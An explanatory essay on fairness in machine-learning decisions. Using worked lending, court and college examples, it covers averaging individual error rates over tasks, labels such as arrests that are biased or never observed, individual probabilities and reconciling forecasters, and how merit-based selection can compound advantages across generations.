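The rule, *(α, β)-average individual fairness*, requires that, for some rate r, at most a fraction β of people have error rates more than α away from r. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.02, at least 98% of people must have error rates within 0.05 of r, so the rates of any two of them differ by at most 0.10. The rule doesn't limit the error rates of the rest. The same approach works for false positive or false negative rates, which average only over the tasks in which a person's true label is negative or positive, respectively.

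Random guessing always satisfies the rule. If the company tosses a coin for every decision, everyone has an error rate of exactly 0.5, whatever the labels are. A fair solution therefore always exists, and the company can look for a more accurate one.

Averaging over tasks allows an accurate solution in cases where none was possible before. When the loan was the only task, the lender had to give everyone the same chance because Ben and Bo have the same features but different labels. Suppose the lender also makes three other predictions about them, their labels agree on all three, and its classifiers get these right. It can then toss a coin for both men's loans, and each man's error rate will be 0.5/4, or 0.125. Other people's rates also need to be close to 0.125, which is much better than 0.5.

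### Three people and four tasks

Suppose the company makes predictions about Ana, Ben and Carla for a loan, a phone contract, a tenancy and a job. It has perfect rules for the phone contract and the job. For the loan and the tenancy, it can choose only between rule A, which is wrong about Ben, and rule B, which is wrong about Ana and Carla.

| Scheme | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
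| Rule A for both the loan and the tenancy | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Rule A for the loan, rule B for the tenancy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A coin toss between A and B for each of the two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The first scheme half the time, random guesses otherwise | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Random guesses for all four tasks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first scheme makes the fewest errors, but they all fall on Ben. The second and third are exactly fair and halve his error rate. To do this, the company has to make avoidable errors about Ana and Carla, and the expected total rises from two errors to three. The fourth scheme narrows the differences without helping Ben.

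### AIF-Learn

The 2019 algorithm, AIF-Learn, is also a game between a learner and an auditor, but its auditor reweights people instead of flagging groups. Each person starts with the same weight. In every round, the learner trains one classifier per task to minimise the weighted number of errors, using the same weights for all tasks. The auditor then raises the weights of people whose error rates are too far above the common rate and lowers the weights of people whose rates are too far below it. For each task, the final classifier picks at random among the classifiers trained for that task in all the rounds.

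In the example, everyone starts with a weight of 1/3. Rule A has a weighted error of 1/3 in each task, because it is wrong only about Ben, and rule B has a weighted error of 2/3. The learner chooses A for both tasks, and the auditor raises Ben's weight. Once that weight passes 1/2, rule B has the lower weighted error, and the learner switches to it in both tasks. Ana and Carla now have error rates of 0.5 while Ben's is 0, so the auditor shifts weight back to them. The learner keeps alternating, and over many rounds the average approaches the third scheme in the table.

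The learner requires only a subroutine for ordinary weighted learning, so a company could use its existing training software. As with subgroup fairness, the guarantee assumes that this subroutine finds the best classifier, which is hard in the worst case.

### New people and new tasks

The company can calculate error rates only for the people and tasks in its data. Kearns and colleagues treat these as random samples from a population of people and a population of tasks, and prove that the guarantee extends to both populations if the samples are large enough.

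For a new person, the company applies the classifiers it already has. It cannot check that person's error rate beforehand, which is why the definition exempts a fraction β of people. For a new task, the company needs the labels of its original sample but need not run the game again. It saves the weights from each round, trains a classifier for the new task with each set of weights, and picks among these classifiers at random. The weights reflect which people are hard to predict, and this information remains useful if the new task resembles the old ones.

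The number of tasks matters because each person's rate is an average over them. Suppose Ben's error rate over all possible tasks is 0.2. In a random sample of 50 tasks, his measured rate could easily be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. So a company could equalise the measured rates exactly and still leave noticeable differences in the true rates.

Kearns and colleagues tested AIF-Learn on Communities and Crime, treating 200 neighbourhoods as the individuals and 50 of the variables, converted to yes-or-no labels, as the tasks. Their baseline mixed the most accurate classifiers with random guesses, like the fourth scheme above. As they tightened the limit on differences, the neighbourhoods' error rates moved closer together and the average error rate rose. AIF-Learn had clearly lower error rates than the baseline at the same level of fairness. They used synthetic data to test how well the results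 carried over to new people and tasks. As in the 2017 experiment, the real data described places rather than people, and 50 census variables are a loose substitute for 50 decisions that affect someone's life.

### What an average over tasks can hide

The second and third schemes in the table are equally fair by this definition, but Ben might care a lot about which one the company uses. Under the second, he is certain to be wrongly refused the loan, and the correct decision about his phone contract offsets this in the average. If the loan would have saved his business, an error rate of 0.25 that matches Ana's is little comfort. The company could give the loan more weight, but it would have to decide how much, and the tenancy might matter more to Ana. Equal false negative rates over tasks would not solve this problem either, because they also count a lost loan and a lost phone contract as one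 error each.

The rule also needs someone who controls all the tasks. If a bank, a landlord and an employer each use their own classifier, none of them can offset the others' errors, and they may not even know about those errors.

Separate decision makers can still fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) defines *systemic failure* as every decision maker's system failing the same person, and compares how often this happens with the rate expected if the systems' errors were independent. If three independent classifiers each misclassify about 10% of people, all three should misclassify only about 0.1%. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined sets of three deployed models and found that, in every dataset it studied, all three failed on the same case more often than expected. The models in each set did the same task,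 so this doesn't establish that errors also concentrate on the same people across different tasks. If they do, average individual fairness addresses a real problem, because when everyone it covers has an error rate near 0.25, none of them can be certain to be misclassified in every task.

Two other proposals equalise individual error rates without averaging over tasks. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) defines *individual equalized odds* by comparing error rates only among people with the same non-sensitive features. This would stop a lender from treating Ben differently from a woman with the same credit score, debts and true label, but it would still allow his risk of a wrongful refusal to be five times Ana's.

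Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021) instead let the decision maker collect more information about some people than others. It gathers features about each person until it is confident enough in its prediction, so that the expected error rate is similar for everyone. A lender might approve Ana from her credit score alone but ask Ben for bank statements. This can lower Ben's risk of an error without raising Ana's, which neither the auditor's penalties nor AIF-Learn's weights are designed to do. But it takes up Ben's time and reduces his privacy, and the method works only if further information about him exists and helps to predict his label.

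Subgroup fairness and average individual fairness both count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the recorded label. If the label records arrests rather than crimes, an auditor can find equal error rates in every group, and AIF-Learn can equalise them for every person, while the error rates for predicting who committed a crime remain unequal.

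## Whether the recorded labels are the truth about a person (2016–2026)

The problem with arrest records applies to other recorded outcomes too. Joseph and colleagues assume that an accurate mapping from features to true quality exists, and they promise fairness only while the lender learns and uses that mapping. The lender has to learn it from recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong, the lender will rank people by the wrong quality, and more data will only make it more confident in that ranking. Equal individual error rates depend on the records even more directly, because the records define what counts as an error.

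### Arrests in place of crimes

A court may want to know who will commit a crime, but as Chouldechova and Roth point out, it only has data on whom the police arrest, and there is reason to believe that arrests, especially for drug crimes, are skewed towards minority groups that the police watch more closely.

Suppose two districts have 1,000 defendants each, and in both districts 200 of them would commit a drug offence if released. In the heavily policed district, the police would arrest 60% of the offenders and, by mistake, 5% of the others. In the lightly policed district, the figures are 20% and 1%. The court predicts arrests. It detains each person with probability 0.8 if the police would arrest them and 0.1 if not, so individual error rates are equal on the recorded labels.

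| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend, police would arrest | 120 | 40 |
| Would offend, police would not arrest | 80 | 160 |
| Would not offend, police would arrest | 40 | 8 |
| Would not offend, police would not arrest | 760 | 792 |
| False positive rate for arrests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| False negative rate for arrests | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate for offences | 0.135 | 0.107 |
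| False negative rate for offences | 0.48 | 0.76 |

The gap in false positives between the districts is much smaller than the gap between individuals. Among people who would not offend, 48 face a detention risk of 0.8, and the rest face a risk of 0.1. Forty of those 48 live in the heavily policed district.

In general, if a is the shared false positive rate on the recorded labels, b is the shared true positive rate, and a share e of the truly negative people have the wrong label, their average false positive rate is

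(1 − e)a + eb = a + e(b − a)

and those with the wrong label face a risk that is b − a higher than everyone else's. A court that predicted arrests perfectly, with a = 0 and b = 1, would detain all 48 for certain. The better the court separates the recorded labels, the more unequally it treats people with the same true label.

Someone who knew the four arrest rates could correct the district totals. If n of the 1,000 people in the heavily policed district are offenders, the 160 arrests there give 0.60n + 0.05(1,000 − n) = 160, so n = 200. The same calculation gives 200 in the other district. But they still wouldn't know which 40 of the 160 people arrested are innocent. A correction that works for comparing groups can therefore be useless for equalising error rates between individuals.

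The arrest rates are also hard to determine. Chouldechova and Roth describe how predictive policing can make the problem worse. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a system trained on arrests sends more patrols to the same places. One proposed remedy adjusts arrest counts for how heavily each place is policed, but it works only if its model of how crime, policing and arrests are related is roughly right, and those relationships are hard to infer from data.

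### Labels that nobody observes

With its cut-off at 65, the lender sees only four of the eight labels in the original example. Ana and Eva repay, while Carla and Gita default. Suppose the lender retrains on these records. A cut-off at 80 makes no mistakes on them, so everyone in the records has an individual error rate of 0. Among all eight applicants, however, Ben and Farid have an error rate of 1. If the lender adopts the new cut-off, it will lend only to people like Ana and Eva, and its future records will not show that people like Ben and Farid would have repaid.

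A rule that accepts anyone whose score minus debt is at least 40 fits the same four labels equally well, and it would accept Ben and Farid. The lender can't tell the two rules apart without lending to someone it would normally refuse. If it lent to a random tenth of the people it would normally refuse and counted each of them ten times, its records would represent all applicants on average.

Chouldechova and Roth raise two ethical questions about such exploration. One is whether it harms a particular group more than others, as it would if most of the borrowers who default, and then have that on their record, came from one side of the river. The other arises where people consider it wrong to knowingly choose the worse option for anyone, as in medicine. Refusing to explore then slows learning, which may itself cause unfairness. A court has the same difficulty, since it can learn whether a defendant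 would reoffend only by releasing them.

The algorithms of Joseph and colleagues handle this failure better than the other two. They give everyone equal chances until there is evidence to tell people apart, so they collect labels for people whom a cut-off would exclude. This protects applicants only if the lender starts with equal chances, rather than with years of records produced by a cut-off.

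### Accurate labels with an unjust history

Suppose Nora lives north of the river and Sami south of it. Each has 320 a month left after living costs, and they owe the same amount on old debts. Earlier lenders charged southern borrowers twice as much interest, so Nora pays 40 a month on those debts and Sami pays 80. They each take out a new loan that costs 250 a month. Nora repays hers because she has 280 available, but Sami has only 240 and defaults.

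Both labels are correct, and the lender would have recorded them even if it had accepted everyone. A perfect classifier approves Nora and refuses Sami, with an individual error rate of 0 for each. Sami has no complaint under the equal-error reading or under weakly meritocratic fairness, although the two applicants differ only in how earlier lenders treated them.

Better records would not help here. The lender could treat Sami as someone who would have repaid in a just world, but would then lose money in the actual one. Chouldechova and Roth note that such a correction immediately lowers accuracy, while its benefit depends on believing that the observed world is not worth copying. A lower price might avoid this conflict, because Sami would also repay at 230 a month. The label "would default" therefore describes the terms of the loan as well as the borrower.

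### What someone must assume about the measurements

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish three spaces that other researchers often treat as the same. The *construct space* contains the traits someone would like to base a decision on, such as a student's grit. The *observed space* contains what they can measure, such as answers to a survey about grit. The *decision space* contains the outcomes, such as admission or predicted performance in college. Other examples of a trait and its measurement are intelligence and IQ, job knowledge and years of experience, and propensity to commit crime and family history of crime.

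*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) defines fairness as similar treatment for people who are close in the construct space, which represents their true traits. A college can only compare people in the observed space, which represents their measured traits, so it needs an assumption to connect the two. One such assumption, *what you see is what you get*, is that measurement barely changes the distances between people. Suppose two students' true potential differs by 0.05 and measurement changes any distance by at most 0.01. Their measured distance is then at most 0.06. If the gap between their chances of admission is within 0.02 of that measured distance, their chances differ by at most 0.08.

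If a test takes 0.30 off the scores of one group, two equally able students from different groups are 0.30 apart in the observed space, and a college that treats similar scores similarly may give them very different chances of admission. Friedler and colleagues use the term *structural bias* for measurement that distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. They cite research finding that SAT verbal questions worked differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

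Someone who suspects structural bias often assumes instead that *we're all equal*, meaning that all groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant traits. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading, in which the groups differ, but for reasons outside people's control that the decision should ignore. Under either reading, a rule that gives groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination. They conclude that individual rules discriminate if there is structural bias, and that group rules are unfair if the measurements are accurate.

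Their claim that no method can guarantee fairness under structural bias applies to a decision maker who doesn't know what the bias is. A college that knew the test took exactly 0.30 off could add it back. But the construct space can't be observed, so the college can't work out the size of the bias from test scores alone.

Friedler and colleagues see the 2016 rule of Joseph and colleagues as a bridge between the two views. The rule compares individuals but lets the same feature indicate different quality in different populations, so a lender can learn that a given test score indicates higher quality in one group than in another. Because the lender learns this from recorded outcomes, the rule corrects for a biased feature only if those outcomes are accurate. If arrests are used to measure crime, learning a separate function for each district will only predict arrests more accurately.

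*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version of the framework that also divides the decision space, with creditworthiness as the construct and loan default as what is observed in its place. To equalise error rates for creditworthiness, a lender has to assume that "what you see is what you get" for defaults as well as for features, so that recorded defaults accurately reflect who is creditworthy.

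### Whether Ben has a probability of his own

Even an accurate record of repayment exists only after the loan is made. When Ben applies, the lender has at best a probability that he will repay, and it is unclear where a probability for one person comes from.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of Alice, whose life insurer wants to estimate the chance that she will die within a year. The insurer can use the death rate among women of her age, or among people with her blood pressure, job or marital status. These rates differ, and a group that matches her in every respect contains only her. The problem of choosing which group to use is called the *reference-class problem*.

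It directly affects who counts as better qualified. Suppose the lender looks up how many past borrowers like Ben and Carla repaid.

| Past borrowers with | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| the same credit score | 55% | 70% |
| the same debts | 80% | 40% |
| the same score and the same debts | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

If the lender goes by credit score, Carla is better qualified and weakly meritocratic fairness forbids it to favour Ben. If it goes by debts, the rule forbids it to favour Carla. The last row uses both facts but has too few people to show who is better qualified. Joseph and colleagues avoid the choice by defining quality as the expected reward given all the features in the model, and by assuming that this reward is a linear function of the features, which lets them estimate it for rare combinations. Their ranking still depends on which features are included, so Ben and Carla could swap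 places if the lender added a third, such as years in the current job.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that this is a problem. On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which includes a choice of what to look at and a way of turning it into a number. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with the same genetic mutation. On Höltgen's view, she was right to call it her own risk, but a method had constructed it; it was not a property that already existed to be discovered.

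Höltgen would judge a method by *calibration*, meaning that the predictions over some set of cases add up to the number of events. If a lender gives each of 100 applicants a 60% chance of repaying and 60 of them repay, it can forecast its income correctly without knowing who will repay. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so the lender can choose a method that suits its purpose.

This answers the lender's question better than Ben's. Höltgen accepts that calibration is useful only to someone who cares equally about each event in the set. The lender may not care which 60 people repay, but Ben cares whether he gets the loan. Höltgen also thinks it is unrealistic to expect calibration over a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, although a method's good record gives some reason to trust its next prediction.

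### Predictions that pass every test

One could instead stop asking for the true probability and ask for predictions that nobody can refute. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board that checks a program's predictions of five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either their real outcomes or simulated ones. To simulate an outcome, someone tosses a coin that comes up "survived" with the probability that the program predicted for that patient. The predictions pass if, for every test A in some chosen class,

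| Pr[A outputs 1 on a real case] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a simulated case] | ≤ ε

Suppose a lender's test outputs 1 when an applicant is from the north and repays. Half of all applicants are northern, and 60% of those repay, so the test outputs 1 on 30% of real cases. If the lender's predictions for northerners average only 0.5, the test outputs 1 on 25% of simulated cases. The predictions fail at ε = 0.01 because the two rates differ by 0.05.

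Dwork and colleagues define four levels of scrutiny. At the first, the board sees only patients and outcomes; at the second, it also sees the predictions; at the third, it can run the program on new cases; and at the fourth, it can read the program's code. The first level is closely equivalent to requiring that predictions be right on average within each of many groups. The second is closely equivalent to multicalibration, which also requires this among the members of each group who receive the same prediction. For these two levels, there are predictors that pass the board's tests and are not much more complex than the tests themselves. At the third level, there is strong evidence that some patterns of outcomes have no comparably simple predictor that passes. Because running the program on new cases allows much stronger tests, Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors should at least be able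 to do this.

Predictions can pass every test and still be false. Suppose half of all applicants are certain to repay and half are certain to default, but no feasible computation on their features can separate them. A prediction of 0.5 for everyone passes, although it is wrong by 0.5 about each person. A lender using this prediction would give everyone the same chance, as the useless but fair classifier does, and could not have done better with the same features and computing power. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that someone can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose.

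### Making two forecasters agree

Roth and colleagues aim for agreement between forecasters. Suppose two models give Ben repayment probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. Nobody can check either number on Ben alone. But if the models disagree about many people, those people form a group large enough to check. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find everyone on whom the two models differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
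2. Divide them into those for whom the first model predicts more and those for whom the second does.
3. Compare each model's average prediction in these groups with the actual average outcome, and find the largest discrepancy, weighted by the size of the group.
4. Shift that model's predictions for that group by the discrepancy, then start again.

For example, in a group that contains 10% of applicants, the first model's predicted chance of repayment averages 0.70 and the second's averages 0.50, while 52% of the group repay. The first model is off by 0.18, so the procedure lowers its predictions for the group by 0.18. This reduces its average squared error over all applicants by 0.10 × 0.18², or about 0.003. Each shift reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't go below zero, so the process must end with two models that nearly agree about nearly everyone.

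It needs on the order of 1/(α³ε²) records, ignoring logarithms and constants. For agreement within 10 percentage points on 90% of people, that is 100,000 records. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complex the models are or how much data there is about each person. But it grows quickly as the standard for agreement gets stricter. For agreement within one percentage point on 99% of people, the same formula gives ten billion records.

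They guarantee only that forecasters will agree, which doesn't make the forecasts true. If it rains on half of all days, two forecasters who both say 50% every day already agree, even if each day's weather was fixed in advance. They would have to give up that forecast only if a third person predicted better. The forecasters must also accept the same data. Two models of reoffending that both learn from arrests will come to agree about arrests, but not necessarily about reoffending.

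Roth and colleagues consider Kasey, who is in the 1% of people for whom the models' predictions still differ. They can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but they reply that such people are few enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person. These people are better protected than the 1% left unprotected by the classifier with 99% accuracy, because here the institution knows who they are.

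### Equally accurate models that disagree

Lenders rarely reconcile their models. They train one and use it, though another might have been about as accurate and reached different decisions about some applicants. Roth and colleagues explain that such disagreements arise when people restrict themselves to one class of model, such as linear rules. Their reconciliation procedure can produce models outside that class.

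Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how many people such a choice affects. They start from the best possible classifier, which accepts everyone whose probability p of a positive outcome is above one half. Reversing its decision about one person adds |2p − 1| expected errors, which is 0.2 for someone with p = 0.6 and 0.8 for someone with p = 0.9. If a model is allowed to lose 2 percentage points of accuracy on 1,000 people, it can add 20 expected errors, enough to reverse 100 decisions about people with p = 0.6 or 25 about people with p = 0.9.

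Dai and colleagues then consider every set of decisions within the permitted loss. In a large population, the share of these models that reverse the best classifier's decision about a given person approaches

1 / (1 + exp(C |2p − 1|))

where C depends on the permitted loss and the dataset. The next table gives the average for three standard datasets at a permitted loss of 2 points.

| Dataset | Records | Average share of decisions reversed |
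|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 12% |
| Adult | 46,443 | 7% |
| Heritage Health | 184,308 | 5% |

With a loss of 0.1 points on the German data, almost nobody whose probability is below 0.4 or above 0.6 gets a different decision. With a loss of 2 points, even people with probabilities near 0.1 or 0.9 sometimes get one.

These figures probably overstate what applicants face. The calculation includes every possible list of decisions, many of which no ordinary training method would produce, and it treats estimated probabilities as the true ones. Most of the models are also slightly worse than the best one, though a lender may be unable to tell. If a model is right about 75% of people, chance alone typically shifts its measured accuracy on 1,000 records by more than a percentage point.

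The formula implies that if the lender drew a new model from this set for each applicant, the chance of acceptance would be 1/(1 + exp(−C(2p − 1))). This chance rises with p and is equal for people with equal p, so the lottery would be weakly meritocratic if p is the right measure of quality. If the lender instead draws one model and uses it for everybody, two applicants with the same p may get different decisions every time they apply.

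Dai and colleagues also see an opportunity here, because on the German and health data the lender could remove the whole gap in acceptance rates between groups while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Removing the gap affected individuals unevenly. In the German data, with a permitted accuracy loss of 0.4 points, a randomly chosen model reversed 6.2% of decisions about women and 5.1% about men, while the model that removed the gap reversed 11.6% and 3.3%.

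### Merit at one moment

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which everyone's merit is visible. It models two groups of equal size and a college with places for a share α of the population. People are of high or low type. The college admits high types first and low types only if places remain, and people of the same type have the same admission rate in both groups. Those who attend become or remain high types with probability p, whatever their group. High types who miss out are much less likely to remain high types, and low types who miss out stay low. The next generation inherits the result.

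With α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, both groups tend towards 27% high types. But chance keeps creating gaps between them that take generations to close, especially if college makes a large difference. When college has places for only 10% of the population and each group has about 100 people, the largest gap over 100 generations averages about half the maximum possible.

Pokharel and colleagues then add a small advantage for whichever group is ahead. Its members who miss out on college get an extra probability ε of being high types in the next generation, for example through better contacts. Chance still decides which group gets ahead first, but the lead becomes permanent. With α = 0.3, p = 0.9 and contacts as the only way to keep high status without college, their equations give the following long-run shares of high types.

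| Extra probability ε | Leading group | Trailing group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0% |

The college never prefers a low type to a high type and never misjudges anyone. Yet a child in the trailing group is less likely to be a high type because of places that other people's ancestors won by luck. Pokharel and colleagues kept the model deliberately simple and did not fit it to any real college, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the model is enough to show that fair selection on accurately measured merit can become unfair over time.

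Whether this makes the college's decisions unfair depends on when people think opportunities should be equal. Friedler and colleagues, drawing on the economist John Roemer, describe colleges that want to reward achievement at the time of application, potential at birth, or what applicants would have achieved with equal class backgrounds. A student's true label depends on which of these the college wants to reward. Someone who thinks it should reward achievement at the time of application can defend the college and blame the contacts, which the college doesn't control.

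Joseph and colleagues can also reply that their rule is minimal. It forbids a college from favouring the less qualified, but it doesn't stop anyone from helping people become qualified or from adding places. In the model without the extra advantage, adding places also narrows the gaps that chance creates. With places for half the population instead of a tenth, the largest gap falls from about half of its possible size to less than a tenth of that size.
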